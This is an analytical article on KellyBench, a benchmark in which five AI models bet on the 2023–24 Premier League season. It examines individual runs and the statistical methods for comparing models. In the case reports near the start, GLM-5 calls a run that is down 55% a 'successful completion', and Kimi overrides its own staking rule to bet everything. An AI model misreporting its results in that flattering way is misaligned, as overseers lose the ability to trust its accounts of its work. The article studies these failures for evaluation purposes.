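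Overrating home teams loses just as much money. At odds of 2.8, a £1 bet on a home win has an expected profit of 12p if the home team has a 40% chance of winning, but an expected loss of 16p if the real chance is 30%.

The model made one change in this run. After its bankroll fell to £93, it required a larger apparent edge before betting, and it finished with £189. Because its program was faulty, placing fewer bets probably helped, although the largest apparent edges can also be the largest errors. Correcting the draw rate would have fixed the cause, and might have taken only a few lines of code in a program the model had written itself.

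Another run retrained its random forest on every matchday and still lost 29.7%. Wins on outsiders took it to £464, more than double its starting bankroll, but it kept backing outsiders over the last fifteen matchdays and ended with £155. If the season had ended about a month earlier, this run and a GPT-5.4 run that peaked at £496 might have been among the best in the benchmark. Betting at long odds makes bankrolls swing like this, so the final result depends a good deal on when the season ends.

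In the run that lost 62.1%, GLM-5 noticed on the first day that its program had no Premier League results for Luton Town, who had last played in the top division in 1992, a year before the match files began. Any edge the program found on a Luton match was therefore an artefact of the missing data. The model added a rule to skip Luton matches and kept it all season.

It did not extend the rule to Burnley or Sheffield United. Both had played in the Premier League within the previous three seasons, so the program had results for them, but with earlier squads. Its forecasts for the two clubs looked normal but were unreliable, and the model kept losing money on both. On the first day, it had written that its program, which picked the right result in 50.5% of matches, was barely better than a simple baseline. It called the run a "successful completion" when it was down 55%.

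The GLM-5 run that went bankrupt lasted until matchday 76. It averaged the predictions of a random forest and a gradient-boosting model and used quarter-Kelly stakes. A quarter-Kelly stake is never more than a quarter of the bankroll, so no single bet placed by that rule could have emptied it. Several bets on the same day could have added up to the whole bankroll, or a minimum stake could have taken the last few pounds. In either case, the staking rule would have applied to each bet, but nothing would have limited the total staked.

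### Kimi K2.5

In one run, Kimi wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly staking, but the code that placed the bets never called it. The function uses the formula worked out above for Burnley, multiplied by a quarter and by the bankroll, and returns zero when there is no edge.

That run failed because the model lost the ability to use its tools. As its context grew longer, it began sending a few stray punctuation marks instead of commands, about 50 times in a row. In its reasoning, it wrote "bro, you seeing this?" and noted that the command kept coming back empty, but then sent the same thing again. One of the malformed calls eventually went through as a £251 bet on Burnley against Luton, which was 98% of its remaining money.

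The bankroll before that bet was therefore about £256. Kimi was ahead by 16%, although it had never run the forecasting program it had built.

The match ended 1–1. Grady and colleagues do not say which outcome the bet was on, but since it wiped out the bankroll, it must have been on a home win, an away win or at least three goals. Sky Sports' *Burnley vs Luton Town* (2024) reports that Burnley led from the first half until the 92nd minute, when Carlton Morris equalised. If Kimi bet on Burnley, it was a couple of minutes from accidentally ending up with the largest bankroll of any model in the test. The betting tool accepts any stake up to the full bankroll and does not ask for confirmation, so a model that garbles one call can lose everything.

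In the other ruined run, Kimi did use Kelly. Early in the season, it removed a rule that had kept it from betting on outcomes with less than a 30% chance. But on its last bet, it overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything.

Kimi lost track of the season in two runs. In the run that lost 77.7%, it wrote six final summaries, the first when it still had about £149, and for roughly 18 matchdays it behaved as if the season were over. When it resumed, it bet a tenth of a penny at a time. In the run that fell to £40, it announced 39 times that the season was over.

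The forecasts in the £40 run were no better. Kimi had trained a gradient-boosting program on totals covering 1993 to 2023 and did not update it. Because the program relied on Sheffield United's win rate over the whole period, it calculated an edge of 233% on a match when they were bottom of the league. At odds of 10.0, for instance, an edge that large means giving a team a 33% chance when the bookmaker gives it 10%. Opus's program had made much the same mistake with Burnley, using a general fact about past matches and almost no information about the team itself.

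Kimi's remaining run won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share in the benchmark, but lost 89%. It used a Poisson program based on expected goals, and the bankroll reached £374. In mid-December the model abandoned the program. Later its tool calls broke down and the session ended, after which forced minimum bets continued until the bankroll was £25.

A high share of winning bets means little without the odds. At a 62.3% success rate, a bettor who stakes the same amount every time breaks even at average odds of 1.61 and loses money if the odds are shorter. The stakes also matter, because a few large losses can outweigh many small wins. Forced bets of pennies could not have lost much, so either the software placed larger bets or most of the money had already gone by the time it took over.

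### Stated plans and executed bets

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many did not follow it when they bet. GPT-5.4 wrote about Kelly at length in all its runs but bet flat percentages between 4% and 8%. GLM-5 diagnosed its errors but did not fix them. Grady and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, and regard it as the most widespread failure in the test.

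Other researchers had already described the problem as the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it in Gemma2 27B, an older and smaller Google model. The model had to do a short calculation to score each option, then pick the one with the highest score. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but even then it did not always pick the right option.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that tried to separate a model's beliefs from its actions. The researchers had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available, judged by those beliefs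 and preferences. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the average shortfall by 43%, from 0.467 to 0.268 on the scale of the inferred preferences.

A maze with four possible moves is much simpler than a football season, but the distinction is useful for sorting the runs. Opus's bet on Burnley came from a wrong belief, which the program carried out precisely. Kimi's £251 bet was not based on anything the model believed about Burnley or Luton. GLM-5's runs are the best example of a real gap between belief and action, because the model had the right diagnosis, access to the code and months of simulated time to change it.

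GPT-5.4's flat stakes fit the description less well. Replacing a complicated rule with a simple one can be sensible, especially for a bettor that doubts its own probabilities, because Kelly staking produces the largest bets where the forecast is most overoptimistic. The choice would hardly have mattered for Burnley, since a flat 8% of £220 is £17.60 and Opus's quarter-Kelly stake was £17.35. Kimi's unused function would not have saved its other runs either, with an edge of 233% on Sheffield United as an input.

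One proposed remedy for the knowing-doing gap is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it, so that the model does not have to carry out each step itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for problems in which a model can state the right algorithm but makes mistakes when following it. Every model in KellyBench had this option, but a model could still fail to run its program or to place the bet the program calculated. Kimi did not run its program, and neither did the Gemini run that lost £10 at a time without using its Kelly code.

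A fully automatic program avoids both failures but creates another risk. Opus's +21.5% run and Gemini's −63.6% run each followed a fixed program all season, about as closely as any model in the test, and finished 85 percentage points apart.

### Runs as case reports

The stories above have much the same strengths and weaknesses as medical case reports, which are doctors' published accounts of single patients. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014) reviews the arguments for and against them. Case reports are good for detecting things nobody had thought to look for. For example, the first published warning that the sedative thalidomide was causing birth defects was a letter to a medical journal in 1961. But a case report can't establish a cause, and it can't give a rate because it doesn't include the number of people who could have had the problem.

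KellyBench's main results record six ruined runs as the same −100%, but the individual accounts show different causes. One model lost its money through a garbled command, another by accepting bets it predicted would lose money, and another by staking everything on a final bet. These failures need different fixes. A limit on stakes would have prevented the accident with Burnley and Luton, but it would not have stopped a model from slowly losing money on bets it predicted would lose.

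Reading the record of a run can also reveal faults in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where models act as an airline's customer service staff. Leaving out those tasks nearly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original scores had made the models look much less reliable than they were. In KellyBench, the unexplained minimum bets in Kimi's £25 run deserve a similar check.

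Causes are harder to establish. Grady and colleagues conclude that Gemini's results show that retraining is important, since the one run that retrained made 33.7% and the other four lost 91% on average. That run also used a different forecasting method and smaller stakes than some of the others, and any of these could explain the result. A GLM-5 run that retrained on every matchday lost 29.7%, while Opus made its only profit with a program it never updated. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators first to count how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, and to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment that changes only that behaviour.

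Readers who rely on the published accounts, which include the 39 announcements and the 98% bet, may also think that the typical run ended in some kind of breakdown. Of the five KellyBench runs without a published story, at least four had middling results: two of GPT-5.4's, Opus's −18.8% and GLM-5's −51.9%. These runs may have been uneventful, with a mediocre program losing the bookmaker's margin week after week. When there are too many runs to read in full, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading a random sample as well as the runs with extreme scores.

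We also can't predict the next run from these stories. Kimi placed its accidental bet in one run out of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72% for the share of runs with an accident of that kind.

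## What the spread between runs can show

How much money a model makes in a KellyBench run depends on its skill, but also on the strategy it happens to build, the matches it happens to bet on, and the season it bets in. Strategies and bets differ from run to run, so averaging over more runs reduces their effect. The season is the same in every run, so extra runs can't show how the models would have done in a different season.

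Differences in strategy can start early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that attempts by the same model often diverge within the first few percent of their text. These small differences then lead to different solutions. A KellyBench model that picks a forecasting method before the first match may still be using it months later.

Two runs with equally good programs can also bet on different matches, and one win at long odds can decide a run's overall result, as Aston Villa's win at Arsenal did for GPT-5.4's best run. Whether a run bet on Villa was luck, and varied between runs. But the match had the same result in every run, so if Villa had lost, no run could have won that bet.

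Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same separation for tests made up of many questions. With seasons in place of questions, the formula is:

variance of a result = variance between seasons + average variance between runs in the same season

Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Repeating the test would show no variation, but the two-question lead would still mean little, because a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five. KellyBench covers only one season, so the first term on the right of the formula is unknown.

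### A season of bets with no edge

Suppose a bettor places 100 bets at odds of 1.90, each with a 50% chance of winning, and stakes 4% of the current bankroll on each one. The expected loss is 5p per £1 staked, close to what the bookmaker's margin costs in KellyBench. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1.036 and each loss multiplies it by 0.96.

| Wins out of 100 | Return on the season | Chance of at least this many wins |
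|---|---|---|
| 40 | −64% | 98% |
| 45 | −48% | 86% |
| 50 | −24% | 54% |
| 54 | +3% | 24% |
| 60 | +63% | 3% |

The bettor needs 54 wins to make a profit, only four more than expected, so about 24% of such seasons end in profit. Among 25 runs by bettors like this, about six should be profitable. The five KellyBench models had three, so those winning runs are no evidence of skill.

These results aren't good evidence that the models bet worse than this bettor either. If the 25 runs were independent and each bet like this bettor, three or fewer would make a profit about 11% of the time. Many runs also used larger stakes, which make a profit less likely without an edge. At 8% per bet, the bettor needs 55 wins to make a profit, and the share of profitable seasons falls to 18%.

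Each model's best run means even less. A model with no edge has a 75% chance of making a profit in at least one of five independent runs, compared with 56% for three runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reporting only the best run "identifies the luckiest draw".

A single season is also a poor way to recognise skill. A bettor with an edge of 5p per £1 at these odds would win 55.3% of bets and make a profit in about 64% of seasons. A profitable season is about 2.6 times as likely with this edge as without one. It is therefore some evidence of skill, but not much if skilled bettors are rare.

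A bettor would need about 1,400 bets for an edge of 5p to be two standard errors above zero. The standard error is the typical distance between an average from a limited sample and the true average. The KellyBench models placed between 115 and 360 bets per run, and extra runs can't provide 1,400 independent bets because the season has only 380 matches.

Real betting records have the same problem. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) reports a strategy that returned 3.5% over 56,435 simulated bets on past matches, far too many for luck to be a likely explanation. When the researchers tried it on upcoming matches, partly on paper and partly with their own money, it returned 6.2% on 672 bets. If all those bets had been at the same odds, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points. By itself, the second result is compatible with no edge, even though the return was higher.

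A profit can also depend on a few matches. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) tested a forecasting program on 280 matches, betting at exchange odds during play. The program made a small profit with Kelly stakes, but would have made a loss without its two most profitable matches.

### Choosing three of the five runs

The five Opus returns show how much the averages in the first release could depend on which three runs it happened to include. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and they give these average returns:

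+2.5%, +0.8%, −3.7%, −7.8%, −11.0%, −12.3%, −14.0%, −19.6%, −21.3% and −25.8%

In two of the ten cases, the headline would have been that Opus made money, even though the model, season and software were the same.

Gemini's averages range even more widely. Three of the ten choices give −43.3%, three give −55.4%, three give −87.9%, and the one made up of the three ruined runs gives −100%. Still, Gemini's best average is below Opus's worst, so any three runs of each would have put Opus ahead. The difference may be less reliable than this suggests, because the exercise only reuses runs that took place. It can't include a ruined Opus run, for example, because none of the five ended that way.

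The order of Opus and GPT-5.4 is much less stable. GPT-5.4's three unpublished returns average a loss of 13.6%. If each return equaled that average, GPT-5.4 would be ahead in 58 of the 100 ways to pair three Opus runs with three GPT-5.4 runs, and Opus would be ahead in the other 42.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found a similar result with far more runs. They had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

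Separating KellyBench's top two models, Opus and GPT-5.4, would take many more runs. Each model's returns have a standard deviation of about 25 points, while their averages differ by 3.3. Each model would need roughly 900 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. At $2,000 a run, GPT-5.4's runs alone would cost $1.8 million, and the result would only show which model did slightly better in one season.

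### A rough interval for each average

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for an average, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For Opus, the standard deviation of the five returns is 24.4 points. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10.9. With so few runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples:

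−11.2 ± 2.78 × 10.9 = −41.5% to +19%

Opus's five runs are therefore compatible with a model that loses two fifths of its money in an average run, and with one that makes a decent profit. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Mean return | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | about −40% to +25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −41.5% to +19% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −92% to −11% |
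| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −138% to +6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −102% to −77% |

The lower ends of the intervals for Gemini and Kimi are impossible, since a model can't lose more than 100%. The formula assumes that returns follow a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but returns have no upper limit, and several runs lost exactly 100%. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) warns that this kind of interval can mislead when scores lie near a limit, even with ten runs. It uses the bootstrap instead, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly on small test sets.

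The Opus interval is less distorted than Gemini's because none of its runs came close to the floor of −100%. The same calculation on the logarithms of the final bankrolls, which have no lower limit, gives a range from −40% to +23% for a typical run. This is close to the first interval, which suggests that the floor had little effect on it. If Opus went broke in one run in twenty, five runs could easily include no such case, and neither interval accounts for that possibility.

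A task can also look settled after a few runs simply because they happened to agree, according to *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error. In its results, the average interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

This probably happened to Opus in the first release, which seems to have included three of its runs. Those runs give an interval of −35% to +13%. The interval widened when Grady and colleagues added two more runs, although extra data normally narrows an interval.

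### Tests on matchdays and on whole runs

Grady and colleagues tested the differences between models using results from individual matchdays. For each model, they pooled the daily changes in the logarithm of the bankroll from all five runs, up to 600 values. They then compared each pair of models with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every matchday from one model with every matchday from the other and counts how often each model did better. If the models don't differ, the split should be close to even. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one when there is no real difference.

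With ten pairs of models compared, one pair could easily look different by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on. After correction, the p-value was 0.209 for Opus against GPT-5.4 and below 0.001 for Opus against Gemini. Five of the ten pairs had corrected p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

Grady and colleagues warn that pooling may overstate significance, because every run has the same fixtures and the real sample is therefore smaller than it looks. The days within a run are also related. A run that stakes too much in August will usually do so in April too, with the same program. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* uses the term pseudo-replication for treating measurements that depend on each other as separate experiments, a mistake that inflates the sample size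 and produces false positives. In KellyBench, each run is one separate experiment, so each model has five.

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, cites work in which standard errors more than tripled when they allowed for repeated answers to the same question. Tripling the standard error has the same effect on precision as cutting the data to a ninth. If that ratio applied to KellyBench, 600 matchdays would give as much precision as about 67 independent ones.

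The test also favours a model that does better more often, even if its average profit is lower. A model that bets once a day at odds of 12.0 on outcomes with a 10% chance would make an average profit of 20p per £1, but it would lose on nine days out of ten. A model that bets a penny a day would do better on those nine days, so the test would rank it higher. This may help explain why, in the pooled tests, Opus differs significantly from GLM-5 (p = 0.010) but GPT-5.4 does not (p = 0.057), although GPT-5.4 had a better average return than Opus.

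A test on whole runs avoids both problems, but has very little data. With three runs per model, there are 20 ways to divide six results between two models. In the two most extreme, all of one model's runs beat all of the other's. So p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference. The first release could not have shown a significant difference between any two models by this method. With five runs each, there are 252 ways, and the minimum p is 2/252, or about 0.008.

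For Opus and Gemini, Opus has the better result in 20 of the 25 possible pairings of runs. It loses the other five because Gemini's +33.7% beats every Opus run. There are 19 arrangements at least this favourable to Opus and 19 at least this favourable to Gemini:

p = 38 / 252 = 0.15

The next table compares the two methods. The whole-run values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and some are ranges because of GPT-5.4's unpublished returns.

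| Pair | Pooled matchdays, corrected | Whole runs, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 0.209 | at least 0.69 |
| Opus and GLM-5 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Opus and Gemini | below 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Opus and Kimi | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 | 0.057 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | below 0.001 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi | 0.002 | 0.008 |

In comparisons of whole runs, the only clear differences are between Kimi and two other models, Opus and GPT-5.4, whose worst runs beat Kimi's best. But the p-values for these two comparisons rise to 0.08 after the Holm correction for ten pairs. With five runs per model, no pair can reach significance after this correction. With six, a pair could, because the smallest possible p-value would be 0.002 before correction and 0.02 after.

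The runs do support a broader conclusion, that Opus and GPT-5.4 as a group did better than the other three models. Pairing each of their ten runs with each of the other models' 15 runs gives 150 pairings, and the Opus or GPT-5.4 run did better in about 135. If the results did not depend on the model, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times. Because this grouping was chosen after looking at the results, that probability should be multiplied by ten, the number of ways to divide five models into a pair and a trio, which still leaves about one in 100.

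The evidence therefore supports two tiers, with GPT-5.4 and Opus above the rest in this season, but not an order within either tier. Even the pooled tests found no significant differences for GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi. The gap between Opus and Gemini may well be real, given Gemini's three ruined runs, but five runs each are too few to confirm it separately.

### Fifty thousand simulated seasons

For Opus, Grady and colleagues also ran a bootstrap. Each simulated season took these steps:

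1. Choose one of the five real runs at random.
2. For each matchday, draw one of that run's daily log returns at random. The same day can come up more than once.
3. Add up the draws to get the result of the season.

About 33% of the 50,000 simulated seasons ended in profit. The KellyBench paper concludes that Opus has some potential to make money but does not consistently beat the market.

The 33% is close to the 24% for the bettor with no edge, so it is not a sign of skill. It also depends heavily on the one profitable run, which supplies a fifth of the simulated seasons. Without that run, the figure would fall to between 16% and 29%, depending on how many of the run's simulated seasons made money. The run that lost 0.3% probably raises the figure too, because shuffling the days of a nearly break-even run should produce a profit about half the time.

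This procedure estimates how a single season might end, not how precisely the five runs measure Opus's average. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the standard version, which draws as many subjects as the original sample had and then draws observations within each. For Opus, that would mean drawing five runs at a time, resampling their matchdays and averaging the five results. These averages would vary less than the single seasons do.

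A large number of repetitions doesn't make up for having only five runs. It only removes the randomness of the simulation itself, so 50 million would give about the same 33%. *Learning Gaussian graphical models from correlated data* tested a bootstrap on simulated data from related people. The families in that test correspond to runs here, and Opus has only five. With 40 families, the bootstrap still produced about 1.5 times as many false positives as intended. In simple cases, the problem went away with more families.

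Drawing days at random also breaks up the order of events. In the run that lost 0.3%, Opus replaced its faulty program after the first match. The simulation can move that opening loss of 12.7% to March, repeat it three times, or leave it out. It also treats a run's average daily result as typical of its strategy, although that average includes the luck of its bets.

### Average return and average growth

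The ranking also depends on whether one averages returns or KellyBench's logarithmic reward. Suppose one model doubles its money in four runs and goes broke in the fifth, while another loses 10% in all five. The first has the higher average return, at +60% compared with −10%, but the second has the higher average reward, at −0.105 compared with negative infinity.

Both rankings can be right, for different bettors. The average return is the right measure for someone who gives the model five separate bankrolls and adds up what comes back. If the bettor instead gives it one bankroll and leaves the money in season after season, the logarithm is the right measure, because losing everything once leaves no money for later bets.

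One way to separate GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi on the logarithmic scale is to assume that a ruined run kept a small sum. The next table shows the loss that would produce each model's average log bankroll if every run had lost that much.

| Sum credited to a ruined run | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | −65% | −86% | −90% |
| £1 | −78% | −96.6% | −96.1% |
| 1p | −91% | −99.8% | −99.4% |

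GLM-5 ranks first of the three in every row, but Gemini and Kimi swap places when the sum falls below about £2. Nothing about betting justifies choosing a sum on one side of £2 over the other, so their order on this scale is arbitrary. Gemini's average return is more than 23 points higher than Kimi's, largely because of its one good run, but Kimi has the higher median across five runs, at −89% against −100%.

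### Another season

All of these intervals, tests and simulations use results from 2023–24, an unusually high-scoring season. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of a match having two or fewer goals is 50% at the historical average and 36% at the 2023–24 average.

On opening night, Opus's program estimated a 49.5% chance that Burnley against Manchester City would have two or fewer goals, and bet on that at odds of 2.2. At those odds, a £1 bet on two or fewer goals in an average match would have an expected profit of 10p in a typical season and an expected loss of 20p in 2023–24. Bookmakers adjust their odds as a season goes on, and a good program would adjust too. But 2023–24 was a particularly bad season for programs that relied on long-run averages, and this affected every run that used one.

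The same forecasting model and betting rule can produce very different results from one season to the next. *Asian Handicap football betting with Rating-based Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Constantinou, 2020) applied one model to 13 Premier League seasons, placing £1 bets whenever the model's probability exceeded the one implied by the odds by a set amount. With a threshold of eight percentage points and average market odds, the bets made a profit of 28% of the amount staked in 2006–07 and a loss of 9% in 2007–08, though these seasons had only 34 and 45 bets.

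Over all 13 seasons, that threshold produced 814 bets and a profit of 5.5%. Most of the profit came from the five seasons for which eight points turned out to be the most profitable threshold. The return was 13% in those seasons, compared with 0.7% in the other eight. Even with a threshold chosen afterwards for each season, 2007–08 and 2009–10 lost money. The forecasts for 2007–08 were the most accurate of all 13 seasons, presumably because that season's results were easier to predict, for bookmakers as well. Constantinou warns against drawing conclusions from one season or tuning a model to it.

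Results on other tasks also shrink in a new period. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished flight-delay programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code. The spread between runs halved, so part of the difference between good and bad runs was specific to the year the agents had tuned on.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested AI stock traders in a rising market, a slow decline, and a crash followed by a recovery. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models of 2026. To separate skill from market conditions, Wang compared each decision with the same decision on a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill. KellyBench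 could also compare each bet with random bets at similar odds around the same date, so that a season full of surprise results would help the random bets as much as the model's.

Spreading the runs over several seasons would give a more precise estimate of a model's general ability. Let B be the variance between seasons and W the variance between runs in one season. The average of five runs in one season estimates that ability with a variance of B + W/5. With one run in each of five seasons, the variance is (B + W)/5, which is smaller whenever B is greater than zero.

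KellyBench already includes the 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21 seasons, which Grady and colleagues set aside for training models. They publish no results for these seasons, but even one run per model in each would give a first estimate of B, which five runs in 2023–24 cannot provide. The seasons would be imperfect tests because the files for 2000–01 contain no earlier bookmakers' odds, and 2020–21 took place largely without crowds, which weakened home advantage. Any model trained on these seasons would also have an unfair advantage.

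## What good runs had in common

Five runs per model are too few to rank most of the models, but pooling all 25 runs allows a comparison of better and worse ones. Grady and colleagues compare forecasting accuracy, retraining, common failures and the quality of each run's strategy. These comparisons are all correlational, because the researchers did not assign some runs to retrain and others not to. A behavior common in good runs may therefore simply be typical of the models that produced them.

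### Forecasts against the odds

Log loss, a penalty score for forecasts, can be used to compare a model with the bookmaker on the same match. Before Manchester City won at Burnley, Opus's program gave City a 33.0% chance of winning, while the bookmaker's odds implied 71.0% once the margin was removed.

- Opus: −ln(0.330) = 1.11
- Odds: −ln(0.710) = 0.34

The gap is +0.77, and a positive gap means the model did worse. If Burnley had won, the gap would have been −1.22, in Opus's favour, so only an average over many matches is informative. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the lowest score on average.

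Grady and colleagues averaged this gap over the bets each model placed. The last column converts that average into the probability the model typically gave to the actual result, compared with the probability implied by the odds.

| Model | Average gap | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 1.6% lower than the odds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 1.6% lower |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 5.3% lower |
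| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 6.6% lower |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 7.7% lower |

All five models forecast worse than the odds on the bets they placed. Apart from the tie at the top, they rank in the same order on forecasting as on average return. Grady and colleagues conclude that the losses came mainly from weak forecasts and were made worse by poor staking.

Even the smallest of these gaps is large compared with the differences between bookmakers. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) scored the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches. The bookmakers' average scores ranged from about 1.004 to 1.006, a difference of 0.002, which is an eighth of the gap for Opus and GPT-5.4.

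The gaps also depend on whether the bookmaker's margin was removed. Raw odds imply probabilities that add up to about 105.3%, which lowers their log loss by about 0.05 when the score covers home win, draw and away win. That is three times the gap for the two leading models. Grady and colleagues define the gap using "market implied probabilities" and don't specify whether these include the margin. If they do, Opus and GPT-5.4 may have forecast better than the bookmaker. The ranking of the models would change much less, because the same error would affect all five.

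In the earlier growth formula, the expected growth of the bankroll equals the odds' expected log loss minus the bettor's. With a gap of +0.016, someone who spread their whole bankroll over the possible results in proportion to their own forecasts, at odds with no margin, would therefore lose about 1.6% of it per match. After 202 such bets, the number in an average Opus run, 4% of the bankroll would be left. Opus kept 89% on average because it staked far less than its whole bankroll on each match.

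### Why log loss may be steadier than profit

Unlike profit, log loss doesn't depend on stakes. It also compares the model with the bookmaker on the same match, so a surprising result usually worsens both scores.

Suppose a program gives a 60% probability to outcomes with a true chance of 50%, and the bookmaker offers odds of 1.90. After 200 bets, the program's expected log-loss gap is 1.4 standard errors above zero, while its expected loss of 5p per £1 staked is only 0.7 standard errors below zero. Detecting the program's weakness as clearly from profit would take nearly four times as many bets.

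Log loss still depends partly on the season's luck. If outsiders win unusually often, a program that overrates them gets a better log loss and a higher profit. Because both rankings are based on the same bets, their matching order is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Profit is also a poor measure of accuracy because a bettor can make money, by luck or systematically, without forecasting better than the bookmaker. In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) showed this using simulations and data from three sports.

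### How choosing bets biases the comparison

Any model that bets where its own probability is furthest above the one implied by the odds tends to pick outcomes whose chances it has overestimated, as Gemini did in its −63.6% run.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates as a whole are unbiased. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), adds that the chosen option may still be the best one available, even though it is a mistake to believe its estimate.

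Suppose each side in a set of matches has a 50% chance of winning, and a program estimates the home side's chance at 40%, 50% or 60% equally often. Its estimates are right on average, and its log-loss gap over all matches is 0.014. At odds of 1.90, it bets only when it gives one side a 60% chance, so its gap on the bets it places is 0.020. By its estimates, those bets should make an average of 14p per £1, but they lose an average of 5p.

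*JockeyBench* (2026), a test in which AI models bet on horse races, found this pattern in all nine of its models. The horses they backed under the Kelly rule won less often than they had predicted, whether the model set the probabilities itself or wrote code to do it. The worst example given is GLM-5.3-Flash, which gave its selections an average chance of 16.8%, while 5.2% of them won. Equal stakes would have made little difference, with a loss of 55% compared with 56% for Kelly stakes. Across all their top picks, however, including those not worth a bet, seven of the nine models predicted too few wins when they set the probabilities themselves.

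The KellyBench gaps therefore measure how wrong the models' forecasts were on the matches they bet on. That is the right measure for explaining losses, but not a clean measure of forecasting skill, because the models had different standards for placing a bet. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets per run and Gemini placed 360. Gemini's average probably includes more matches on which its forecasts were close to the odds, which would make its forecasts look better than they were. Scoring every program on all 380 matches would separate forecast quality from the choice of bets.

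Selection also helps explain why so many backtests showed profits that later bets didn't make. Suppose a model tries 20 worthless betting rules on 400 past bets each, at odds of 1.90. Every rule loses 5% in the long run, but the best of the 20 will typically show a profit of about 4%. Grady and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to football changing over time, which may be part of the explanation. But selection alone could produce the result of a feature-selection test they describe, in which every input chosen for its results on one set of matches failed to help on later ones.

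### Profiting from worse forecasts

Profit is still possible with a positive gap. Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a bettor can have worse forecasts than the bookmaker and still make money, provided the two make different mistakes. The bookmaker has to offer a price on every match, while the bettor chooses which prices to accept.

Suppose a bookmaker prices every match as 50–50 and offers odds of 1.90, but the home side's real chance is 60% in some matches and 40% in the others. A program correctly identifies which matches are which but exaggerates the chances, giving 80% and 20%. Its log-loss gap is +0.085, slightly worse than Kimi's, but its bets win 60% of the time and make a profit of 14p per £1 staked.

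Whether the bankroll grows or shrinks then depends on how much the bettor stakes. For a bettor who believes the 80% figure, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 58% of the bankroll, which would shrink the bankroll by about 9% per bet in the long run. Staking a quarter of that amount would grow it by about 1% per bet.

Hubáček and Šír get this effect by training a program to make forecasts that are less correlated with the odds. Grady and colleagues describe no run that tried this, and several runs did the opposite by feeding the odds into their programs. The gaps probably explain much of the losses, but a run could have made a profit without forecasting better than the bookmaker.

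### Retraining and changing course

After each matchday, a run could adapt by retraining its program on the new results or by changing its method because the old one was losing money. Grady and colleagues found that the runs they classed as fully adaptive lost 11.1% on average, the partly adaptive ones 49.6% and the static ones 70.0%.

The paper does not give the size of each group. If the groups cover all 25 runs, their averages match the overall average return of −45.3% within rounding only if six runs were fully adaptive, 13 partly adaptive and six static.

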